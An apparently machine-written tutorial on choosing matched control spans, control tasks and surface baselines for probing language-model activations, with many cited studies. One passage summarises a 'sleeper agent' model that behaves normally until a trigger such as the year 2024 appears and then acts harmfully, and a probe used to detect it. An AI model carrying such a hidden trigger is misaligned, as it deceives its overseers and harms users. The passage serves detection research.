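# Choosing matched control spans in probing and representation studies of language models

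## What a control span is and why a probe needs one

Probing is used to study what information a language model's internal states contain about the text it is processing. A researcher picks a property, such as hedging, and collects the model's internal states on passages that have it and passages that lack it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also succeeds on passages it was not trained on, that is some evidence that the model represents the property. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on which passages without the property the researcher chose for comparison.

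### Activations, spans and probes

Language models read text in tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If every word is one token, the sentence "The bridge is probably safe." has six tokens, including the full stop. The model sends the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. A model the size of BERT, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, computes 72 activations for this sentence. Layers also pass information between tokens, so the activation at "safe" can depend on whether "probably" or "certainly" came before it.

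A span is a run of consecutive tokens that the researcher treats as one unit. A target span has the property being studied, and a control span is a span without that property, chosen for comparison with the target. If the property is hedging, "probably safe" can be a target span, and "certainly safe" in "The bridge is certainly safe" can be its control. Each of these spans has two activations per layer, one per token, which the researcher has to reduce to one vector, usually by taking a single token's activation or averaging the two.

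A linear probe turns that vector into a score by a weighted sum,

score = w · h + b,

where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe this as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible in the activations. A more flexible probe, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the score.

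There is an even simpler method, which needs no training loop. The researcher averages the activations of all the target spans, averages those of all the control spans, and subtracts:

d = mean(h at targets) − mean(h at controls).

The result, d, is a difference-in-means direction, and the score of a new activation is its dot product with d. The control mean is one of the two terms in that difference, so the direction depends on the controls as much as on the targets. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the targets average (3, 1). If the controls average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). If they average (3, 0), it is (0, 1). These two directions are perpendicular even though the target spans are the same, and a researcher could have labelled either of them "the hedging direction".

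Papers often use AUROC to report how well such scores separate the two sets. AUROC is the chance that a random target span scores above a random control span. Suppose two target spans score 5 and 3, and two control spans score 4 and 1. The target span scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### What a high score leaves open

A score close to 1 shows that something in the activations separates the two sets of spans, but not what that something is. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who worked with a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears (such as the year 2024 in place of 2023) and then acts harmfully. They built a difference-in-means direction from pairs of prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger, such as the question "Are you doing something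 dangerous?" followed by yes in one prompt and no in the other. The direction picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation was that triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The direction can still serve as an alarm, but its high score doesn't show that it is the model's representation of danger.

Target and comparison text nearly always differ in many ways at once. Suppose a researcher compares "probably safe" with the last two tokens of "The crew left at noon.", which are "noon" and the full stop. Only the first span contains a hedge, but the second also differs by containing punctuation, ending a sentence, mentioning a time of day and having no adjective. A probe could reach a perfect score using any of these differences. A confound is any difference, other than the property being studied, that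 could produce the result. For example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report that a probe for types of reasoning fell from 100% accuracy to chance once they removed differences in task format.

A probe could distinguish even the much closer pair, "probably safe" and "certainly safe", by recognising the word "probably", without using any more general notion of hedging. The field's best-known control addresses a version of this problem without changing the text.

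### Control tasks: random labels on the same text

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reveals structure in the activations or has simply learned the task from its training examples. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or base-form verb.

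1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in real text.
2. Relabel the whole corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries the tag drawn for it, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

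If the draw for "bridge" is "adverb", then "bridge" is an adverb in "The bridge is probably safe" and again in "They hope to bridge the gap". No grammatical knowledge helps here. The probe can do well only by working out from the activation which word it is looking at and remembering the tag that goes with it. The difference in step 4 is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

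Hewitt and Liang ran this on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, using the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-tagged English. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual remedy for over-flexible probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

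Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The figures below are for the linear probe. The untrained network in the first row takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the first and last rows were calculated by subtracting selectivity from task accuracy.

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
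| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely outperform those on a network that has learned nothing from context. But layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 can rely more on word identity because it is easier to read from that layer.

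In the third column, the same kind of probe scores 75.7, 71.2 or 65.2 depending on which activations it gets, although Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a random-tag task on a trained model and a randomly initialised one, and control accuracy was substantially lower on the random model under all three probing methods. Control accuracy therefore measures the probe and the activations together, and low selectivity may mean only that word identity is easy to extract from the activations.

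### The objection from memorising

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controlled baselines but object to control tasks. A control task gives a word the same tag every time it appears, whereas real words are ambiguous, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. They argue that this makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language.

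It also has a perfect solver that learns no parameters at all. Look the word up in the training set and return its tag; if the word is new, guess the commonest tag. The accuracy of this lookup table is

1 − (share of test tokens that are new words) × (share of test tokens whose tag is not the commonest).

If 5% of test tokens are new and the most common tag covers 15% of the text, a probe that memorises every training word can reach 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%, on the control task. A researcher who picks probes for high selectivity therefore picks ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning words is mostly memorisation.

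Pimentel and colleagues view probing differently, as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which uncertainty about the tag T falls once the activation R is known: I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H is uncertainty. Any probe underestimates this quantity on average, and a better probe underestimates it less, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. Instead of random labels, they propose a control function that removes the context from each activation and keeps only the word's identity, and they measure how much information about the tag is lost. For part of speech, multilingual BERT's activations yielded more information than fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% in each.

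Taken strictly, though, this view leaves probing with little to find. Pimentel and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption, that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. In some languages their estimates fell below the context-free baseline, which the theory rules out; they attribute this to the difficulty of learning from finite data. They recommend that future work properly define "ease of extraction", which is more or less what people who use linear probes wanted to know about in the first place. The critique seems strongest against selectivity as a way to choose probes. The control task still holds up fairly well as a check on how far a given probe could have got by memorising words, and Barez and colleagues still list control-task baselines among their standards for probing studies.

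### Changing the labels and changing the text

A control task scrambles the labels but keeps the text and activations the same, so researchers can ask how much of the probe's score could come from learning arbitrary labels. A control span instead changes the text that the target is compared with, while the labels keep their meaning. Researchers can then ask which differences between the two pieces of text could explain the score.

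A probe can pass one test and still fail the other. For example, a probe might separate two kinds of reasoning only because one kind always comes as multiple-choice questions. The activations do encode the format, and the probe detects it. Such a probe would have difficulty learning random labels, so its selectivity would be high, but the claim about reasoning would still be false. Only a comparison with other multiple-choice text would reveal the error.

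A study can use both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes for word categories from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings, at 32 training checkpoints of the small model Pythia-160M. It uses one fixed vector per token rather than activations in context, but the same reasoning applies. One control shuffles the category labels among tokens of similar frequency, length and type (such as capitalised words, digits or punctuation). Another leaves the labels unshuffled and replaces the members of a category with other tokens matched on the same features. The study repeats each control 20 times per category, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, which a real score gets when it beats all 20.

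### Why control tasks fit spans badly

Not every span study can use both checks, because control tasks depend on repetition. A probe can memorise the tag of "bridge" because the word recurs, but most longer strings do not recur. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs and 10²⁰ strings of five words.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) extended the control directly to phrases by giving each distinct phrase a random label. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with phrase length, and for the longer phrases control accuracy fell to about chance. The control then no longer distinguishes between probes, because any probe that does well on the real task will look selective. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, had the same difficulty with names of people and places, which are often several words long.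 They called it "not obvious" how to extend the method and compared each model with a randomly re-initialised copy of itself.

Some parsing studies avoid this problem by labelling pairs of words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned a random label to each pair of word types, and noted that this control is harder than one that labels single words because there are more pairs to learn. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to spans in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*. Their probe reads the activations of a span's first and last tokens and predicts how likely the span is to form a phrase in the sentence's parse tree. For the control, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair of words and assigned it to every span with those two words at its ends.

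They scored both tasks by correlation, where 1 is perfect. For two-word spans, the linear probe scored 0.88 on the real task and 0.62 on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 0.26. For ten-word spans, it scored 0.51 and 0.58, a selectivity of −0.07, which means it predicted the random numbers better than the real ones. A small two-layer network was more selective at both lengths, with 0.27 and 0.09, contrary to the usual advice that simpler probes are more selective.

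This control is usable for a probe that reads only the two ends of a span, but it ignores everything in between. "Probably safe" and "probably not remotely safe" would get the same random number because they start and end with the same words. Claims about what a whole stretch of text expresses therefore depend mostly on the control spans.

### The two choices behind a control span

Two kinds of control span are common. A separator control, such as "noon" and its full stop in the sentence about the crew, sits at a sentence end, newline or other delimiter, regardless of the text's meaning. A content-matched control, such as "certainly safe", has the same subject as the target and, as far as possible, the same wording, but lacks the property. Separator controls are easy to collect because a script can find thousands of them from the delimiters alone. Content-matched controls usually have to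 be written or carefully searched for.

The names refer only to the control's position in the text. The researcher must separately decide whether to take the control from the same document as the target or from another. For example, if the target is in "The bridge is probably safe." from an inspection report, the control could come from that report or from a different document.

| | Same document | Another document |
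|---|---|---|
| **Separator** | the end of "The crew left at noon.", later in the report | the end of "Serve warm.", in a recipe |
| **Content-matched** | "certainly safe" in "The bridge is certainly safe for bicycles.", later in the report | "certainly safe" in a copy of the report with that one word changed |

A control span from the same document as the target keeps the author, general topic and layout roughly constant. But the two spans can't share a position, and in a model that reads from left to right, any activation after the target may carry traces of it. A control span from another document avoids this leak and can match the target's position exactly, but an unrelated document has a different subject and format. An edited copy of the report belongs in the same column of the table as the recipe, but it is a far stricter comparison because it differs from the report in only one word,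 while the recipe differs in almost everything.

Published studies seldom vary both choices. The nearest example is probably *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026), although it measures the effect of an intervention on the model rather than a probe's score. It compares whitespace tokens with content words inside the same sequences, which changes the kind of token but keeps the document fixed. It also compares whitespace in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with whitespace in Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, after reweighting for position. The two datasets differ in both subject and format, so a difference in this second comparison could come from either.

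## Listing what differs and testing it without activations

The choice between a separator control and a content-matched one depends on what the comparison must rule out, which in turn depends on the claim. It therefore helps to write the claim down in one sentence before choosing. "The model represents hedging" is too loose, because it could mean that activations differ when a sentence contains a hedging word, or that they differ when the writer is unsure, whatever words express the doubt. The word "probably" is the property itself under the first reading but a confound under the second.

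### A list of differences

The researcher then compares the target spans with candidate controls and lists every way they differ. For the hedging study, the list might look like this.

| Difference | How it could enter the hedging study | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Targets come from inspection reports, controls from recipes | Corpus, document, author |
| Format | Targets sit in paragraphs, controls in bullet points | Genre, newlines, markup |
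| Topic | Hedges cluster in text about weather or medicine | Subject label |
| Length | Hedged sentences run longer | Tokens in the span and its sentence |
| Absolute position | Hedges come after token 500, controls before it | Index of the span's first token |
| Relative position | Hedges sit in the conclusion, wherever that falls | Index divided by document length |
| Token identity | "probably" occurs only in targets | Tokens and adjacent pairs |
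| Frequency | Hedging words are commoner than their replacements | Log count in a large corpus |
| Preceding words | "I think" often comes just before a hedge | The ten or so tokens before the span |

Preceding words are easy to forget because they lie outside the span, but they affect its activations too.

A researcher can't hold everything on the list fixed. Adding "probably" to "The bridge is safe" makes the sentence longer. To match the length, the researcher has to add another word to the control, such as "certainly", and the study then compares doubt with emphatic confidence instead of with a plain statement. A reasonable policy is to hold fixed whatever is outside the claim and easy to match, starting with format, because the reasoning probe of Sahoo and colleagues depended so completely on it. The researcher then needs to measure the remaining differences.

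### Surface baselines

A surface baseline measures these differences without using the model. It is a classifier that tries to predict the same labels as the probe from only visible features of the text, such as length or words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, gives a clear recipe for one.

1. Turn each prompt into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words and less on words that most prompts contain. This weighting is called TF-IDF.
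2. Train the same kind of classifier as the probe on these counts, with the same division into training and test prompts.
3. Repeat with other features: single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone.
4. Compare the probe with whichever baseline scores highest. In that study it was the character sequences.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds counts of digits, commas and capitalised words, and reports the probe's peak score minus the strongest baseline's score. Because the peak is the best result from many layers, this margin may slightly overstate the probe's advantage.

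The choice of baseline can change how a result is interpreted. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Training on shuffled labels gave 10.6%, so the probe had not just learned arbitrary labels. But TF-IDF reached 54.6% without the model, and a probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%. The later layers therefore account for about nine points of the score, although the shuffled-label baseline alone would suggest 53.

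Checking one difference at a time can miss others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studies Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions into six levels by the thinking they demand. Question length was roughly balanced across the levels, yet a classifier using TF-IDF features still predicted the level with 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

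Beating a weak baseline proves little, so the baseline should be trained well. For toxicity, the TF-IDF baseline in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Testing on text from a different source also helps. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained several word-based classifiers on synthetic conversations and kept the best. On the separate evaluation datasets, that classifier did significantly worse than the probe, which makes it less likely that the probe relied on the vocabulary of the synthetic set.

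#### Subtracting scores or combining inputs

Most studies subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. This can hide a real contribution. Suppose length settles half the cases, activations settle the other half, and each classifier guesses on the rest. Both score 75%, and the difference is zero, although a classifier with both inputs could score 100%. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures

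gain = score(features and activations) − score(features alone),

with a constant such as zeros in place of the activations in the second term. Here the gain is 25 points.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain in R² from adding activations to the listed features by the largest gain possible. R² is the share of variation in a numerical target that a predictor explains. If the listed features explain 0.40, the full text determines 0.70, and the features plus activations explain 0.60, the activations account for (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40), or two thirds of the variation that the text determines but the features don't explain.

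### A worked case: detecting overthinking

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often continue checking after they have reached a correct solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claimed in *ROM* that activations mark the point where useful reasoning becomes redundant, and they tested several listed differences against this claim.

They used GPT-4o to divide answers to mathematics problems into solution attempts and to check each attempt. The boundary is the end of the first correct attempt. They took the 20 tokens before the boundary and the 20 after it from each of 61 responses, and trained a linear probe on activations from layer 32 of Qwen3-8B to tell the two sides apart. No tokens from the test responses were used in training.

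Position and wording were two obvious possible confounds. Redundant tokens always come later in a response than useful ones, and solutions tend to end in stock phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is".

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Activations | 85.9 |
| Position features only | 50.3 |
| Activations, position regressed out | 86.4 |
| Activations, tokens matched on relative position | 86.1 |
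| Activations, boundaries taken from other responses | 48.5 |
| Single tokens and adjacent pairs only | 63.4 |
| Activations, those word features regressed out | 84.6 |

The position features were the token's index, its relative index and the response's length. They did not predict which window a token came from, probably because the two windows are adjacent. Within a response, the redundant tokens come only about 20 tokens later on average, and the position of the boundary between the windows varies between responses.

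In the fifth row, each response received another response's boundary location. The probe fell to chance, so a before-and-after layout isn't enough to produce the result. But as Wang and colleagues point out, moving the boundary disrupts both wording and meaning, so they also needed the word features. Those features carry some signal, at 63.4%. To regress them out, they fitted a model that predicts the activations from the words and kept only what it failed to predict, and the probe lost just 1.3 points.

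This is fairly good evidence against position and simple wording as explanations. But the regression removes only what single tokens and pairs of tokens can predict linearly, so the effect of a longer stock phrase could remain. QwQ wrote the responses and Qwen3-8B only read them, so these controls support a claim about Qwen3-8B's activations while it reads redundant reasoning, not while it produces it.

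### Matching tokens in bins

A researcher can remove a difference by regression after collecting the data, or beforehand by picking controls that share the target's value. *Learning to Read Out* uses the second method to pick one matched token for each real member of a WordNet category.

1. Record each token's frequency, character length and type, and also whether it starts with a space, whether it is a special token, and the norm, or length, of its vector in the model.
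2. Divide these measurements into bins, so that every token falls into one combination of bins.
3. For each category member, draw a random token from the same combination. For the animal category, " horse" might get " chair".
4. Train the same probe to pick out the drawn tokens, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy on the real category.

The norm isn't visible in the text, but a probe could use it, so it belongs on the list. Every added feature makes partners harder to find. Five features with five bins each give 3,125 combinations. Pythia-160M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each combination has an average of 16 tokens, and many have none. *Learning to Read Out* relaxes the match when that happens.

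The study also trained a probe on the recorded measurements alone, which is a surface baseline with the norm added. This probe predicted some categories well early in training. From step 512 onward, the probe trained on activations had a higher median accuracy, and by step 1,000 its accuracy on each of the 35 categories was above the 95th percentile for both the matched tokens and labels shuffled within bins.

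Overlap between training and test items is also worth listing separately, since none of the bins accounted for it. Spelling variants such as " dog" and "Dog" could be split between the training and test tokens, and 37% of the category members in the test sets had a variant in training. Keeping variants together lowered the final median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. Accuracy for one category, words for relations, dropped to 0.500 at every checkpoint, so its earlier success had come entirely from the variants.

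### Random labels plus the strongest surface classifier

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, combines a surface baseline with a control task to test for contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's test items during training. The probe has to separate the suspect items from reference items that the model supposedly never saw. Braun argues that the control needs two parts because the property is a difference between two sets. The first part reruns everything with random labels, where any apparent success points to a leak in the procedure. The second is the strongest classifier the researcher can build from how the two sets differ as text.

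Braun's surface classifier receives four groups of features:

- the average of the model's token vectors before any layer has processed them;
- character sequences of three to five characters;
- counts and ratios, such as tokens, digits, punctuation and mean word length;
- the likelihood of the text under a separate model that has not trained on the suspect material.

A further check sorts items into ten length bands and samples them so that both sets have the same length distribution.

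On WikiMIA, a widely used test set that separates seen from unseen Wikipedia text by date, the surface classifier scored about 0.855, where 0.5 is chance. Braun therefore draws no conclusion from any probe on that set. On training and held-out text from the Pile, a large public corpus, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, and no probe detected contamination.

Braun's standard is that someone who sees only the text should do no better than chance. This suits contamination, because nothing in a sentence reveals whether a model has seen it before. It can't apply to hedging, because hedges are visible in the text and a good enough text classifier would find them all, so nothing could beat it. For properties that the text expresses, the baseline should include the confounds and leave out the property, which takes some judgement when both show up as words.

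#### When subtraction invents a result

According to *How High Is 0.6?*, subtracting the baseline can understate what activations add but never overstate it. This is true for ideal predictors with unlimited data, but Braun found that with a few hundred examples, subtraction can greatly overstate the activations' contribution. Braun simulated data with surface differences but no contamination, gave the surface classifier more and more features, and counted how often the test, which was meant to have a 5% false positive rate, reported contamination.

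| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

The simulated activations had 96 numbers each. A classifier with 1,200 features has far more weights to estimate from the same examples, so it learns worse and gives the probe an artificial advantage. Character sequences easily produce thousands of features, so adding them to make a baseline more thorough can make the probe look better.

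Braun's remedy is to compare layers with one another so that the baseline cancels out. But surface signals also vary between layers, and the correction for this was noisier than the chance variation in the test. Once Braun included that noise, the p-value of the only significant result on a well-matched split rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. An ordinary probing study can at least report baselines of several sizes and be wary of a lead of a few points over a very large baseline.

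### Inserting the suspect tokens

When the surface baseline scores well, the probe may or may not be using the same cues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do surprisingly well, but full models mostly succeeded on examples edited so that those classifiers would fail. A strong baseline therefore shows that the probe could be relying on surface cues, and finding out which cues matter requires changing the text.

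Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made such a change in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which had 16,384 entries in most of their experiments. These directions are called features, and each has a strength at every token. Researchers had labelled some of them "reasoning features" because they are strong on written-out reasoning and weak on other text. But reasoning text also often contains words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects those words would show the same pattern.

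Ma and colleagues compared reasoning traces with general web text and selected the 100 features that differed most between the two for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature is strongest in the reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into web text, for example three tokens at the start or scattered through the passage.
3. Measure how far the feature's strength rises, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).
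4. Classify the feature by the largest rise that any method of insertion produced.

A few words in ordinary web text activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the configuration. That range includes rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and it uses the best of several methods, which makes a response more likely. Counting only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the share was still 23% to 66% in the three main models.

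For the features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to write non-reasoning text that would activate them and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it would not. None of the 248 features they examined this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, and a model allowed up to ten rounds of attempts might find exceptions to almost any feature. Running the same search on less disputed features would make the result easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features because a language model could spread information about reasoning across many of them.

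### What a surface baseline can miss

A surface baseline that scores at chance doesn't rule out surface cues, because cues that predict nothing separately can predict the label in combination. Suppose the hedged spans come from reports in bullet points and letters in full paragraphs, while the controls come from reports in full paragraphs and letters in bullet points. Neither source nor format alone predicts the label, so a logistic regression that gives each a weight and adds them up will stay at chance. But the combination of source and format determines every label. If one of the model's layers computes that combination, a linear probe on that layer could reach 100% accuracy with no information about hedging. The researcher can test for this by adding the combination to the baseline, but can only add combinations they have thought of.

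Real datasets contain cues of this kind. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) looked at inference examples that researchers had classed as hard because classifiers given only the hypothesis failed on them. A classifier given the hypothesis and one more word solved 15% of them.

The same problem affects a probe's lead over its baseline. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, and attributes the gap to negation and sarcasm, which word counts handle badly. That is plausible, but activations could also produce this gap by combining visible cues better than TF-IDF does, without representing sentiment. Braun acknowledges that the probe has beaten only the features that the researcher declared. Publishing the list of features lets other people challenge the result by adding to it.

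Wang and colleagues' word features did not rule out that their probe might have detected the end of a solution, whether or not it was correct. They tested this by comparing the 20 tokens after correct and incorrect solutions, which end in similar phrases, rather than by enlarging the baseline. The original probe gave an average overthinking score of 0.80 after correct endings and 0.36 after incorrect ones. A new probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier using only the words. However, only 29 of the 725 endings were incorrect, and only 11 responses contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one. Within those 11 responses, where problem and style stay the same, the AUROC was 0.85, with a lower confidence bound of 0.71.

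## Controls at sentence boundaries and separators

The last test in *ROM* took every activation from just after the end of a solution. Separator controls are cruder because they can use almost any other sentence end, usually one from the same document.

### Building the control

Suppose an inspection report contains this passage: "Dr. Lee arrived at 9 a.m. on Monday. The crew left at noon. The bridge is probably safe." The last sentence is the target, and a script has to find controls for it among the report's other sentence ends. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for most of this task. The paper uses them to find where events end in 2,000 model-written stories, but the same steps can produce controls.

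1. Find the candidate boundaries. Jung and colleagues accept sentence-final punctuation, ellipses (unless the sentence continues in lowercase on the same line) and the ends of non-empty lines. They skip abbreviations and initials, so the passage above has three boundaries, although it has six full stops.
2. Map each boundary to a token. The rules give the position of a character, so the script looks up the token that completes it and takes the activation there.
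3. Drop any token that also contains the start of the next sentence. Jung and colleagues discard these cases and don't substitute a neighbouring token.
4. Drop boundaries inside the target spans or close to them.
5. For each target, draw one or more of the remaining boundaries from the same document, preferably with the same token, such as a full stop on its own.
6. Put all the spans from one document on the same side of the division into training and test data. Jung and colleagues also give every story the same total weight, so that stories with many events don't dominate.

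The minimum distance in step 4 is a matter of judgement. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) kept their comparison points at least three positions away from any boundary, but they were simulating how sentences form and did not use a language model. In a language model, no gap after the target completely removes the target's influence.

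The gap should be at least as wide as the uncertainty about where the target begins and ends. Jung and colleagues ran their event annotator, a language model, three times on the same 30 stories. The F1 score between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 for exact spans and 0.84 when spans that mostly overlapped also counted as matches. But a wide gap leaves less text for controls. Neighbouring events in their stories were 344 characters apart on average, or about 60 words, so a gap of 30 words on each side would often leave no controls between them.

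If the control span ends at a sentence boundary, the target span should too. If the researcher takes the target's activation at "safe" and the control's at the full stop after "noon", the probe can succeed by detecting punctuation. The simplest remedy is to extend the target span to the full stop that ends its sentence.

### Where the boundary rule fails

Punctuation is a good guide to sentence ends in ordinary prose, but not elsewhere. In code, a full stop often joins two names, as in "model.fit". In a numbered list, it may follow the number instead of the sentence. Headings usually have no final punctuation, and Jung and colleagues' rules catch them only because the rules also accept line endings. The same rules treat "Run!" as a complete unit in "'Run!' she said". These cases matter little if the researcher only wants plausible places to take an activation, but they can fill the control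 set with headings and list numbers while the targets are all full sentences.

Researchers usually split reasoning traces into steps at every double newline, the blank line between paragraphs. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can split a block of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and that it works badly for models that use few line breaks. They considered asking a language model to mark the steps, but its divisions varied from run to run and it sometimes altered the text. They instead split at a double newline only if it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

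The stricter rule helps with code and algebra, but it excludes steps that end in an equation or a colon, so the remaining controls come disproportionately from prose. If the targets include steps that end in equations, the rule creates a new difference between the targets and the controls.

A tokenizer may merge a full stop and the newline after it into one token, but keep a full stop in the middle of a paragraph as a separate token. Both mark the end of a sentence, but the two tokens have different initial vectors, so a probe can separate them without any information about the sentences. Paragraph-final controls would therefore be a bad match for targets from the middle of a paragraph.

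Merging also varies between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, a study of rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui (2026) found that Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following newline as one token, while Gemma-3 treats them as two. So the newline's activation comes directly after the last word of the line in Qwen3 and Llama-3, but one token later in Gemma-3. Researchers who compare models should therefore record the actual token at each boundary.

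### What a double newline marks

Even a correctly detected separator may not mark a break in meaning. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, checked whether double newlines mark such breaks in two collections of reasoning traces, s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3. They sampled 20 traces from each collection and ten double newlines from each trace, for a total of 200 double newlines per collection.

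For every sampled mark, they made two comparisons, with about 35 tokens on each side. The first compared the text just before the mark with the text just after it. The second compared the beginning and end of the step before the mark. Three language models labelled each pair as a continuation or a transition, and the majority label was used.

| Share labelled as transitions | s1K-1.1 | OpenThoughts3 |
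|---|---|---|
| Across a double newline | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| Within a step | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Transitions are 13 times as common across the marks as within steps in one collection, and 28 times as common in the other. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the double newline is a simple and reliable, though inexact, proxy for a break in meaning. That seems fair for dividing a trace into steps. The contrast may be somewhat inflated, because in a step shorter than 70 tokens the two passages would have to overlap or shrink, which makes them more likely to be labeled "continuation".

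At roughly 70% of double newlines, the text continues in the same direction, which matters when choosing controls. Suppose a researcher studies backtracking, where a model abandons one approach for another, and takes controls at random double newlines. Nearly every target involves a change of direction and most controls don't, so the probe may have learned to detect any change of direction rather than backtracking specifically. The researcher could test this by labelling the controls as continuations or transitions and comparing the targets only with the transitions.

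### What the control holds fixed and what it leaves free

If the target also ends at a boundary, a same-document separator holds the boundary role constant as well as the document, and with a little care the token itself. A simplified model shows what happens to the difference-in-means direction. Suppose each activation is a sum of three parts:

h = document part + boundary part + local part.

If every target has one control from the same document, at the same kind of boundary, the first two parts cancel in the subtraction:

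d = mean(local part at targets) − mean(local part at controls).

Real activations may not add up this exactly, but the sum shows that the weakness is in the local part. That part contains hedging, if the model represents it, along with everything else about the sentence, such as its subject, tense and length. Averaging over many sentences removes random variation, but not features that regularly accompany a hedge. If hedged sentences in inspection reports are mostly about safety and the others are mostly about who did what, d will contain the topic of safety.

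Position is also uncontrolled unless the researcher matches it or reweights the controls. This matters in reasoning traces because the function of the steps changes as a trace proceeds. Hwang and colleagues also used language models to label what each step does in 30 traces from each collection. In s1K-1.1, planning made up 33% of the first steps and 6% of the last ones, while conclusions made up none of the first steps, 2% of the middle ones and 30% of the last. If the targets cluster near the end of a trace and the controls come from anywhere in it, the probe may separate concluding steps from calculating steps.

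### When separators score as high as targets

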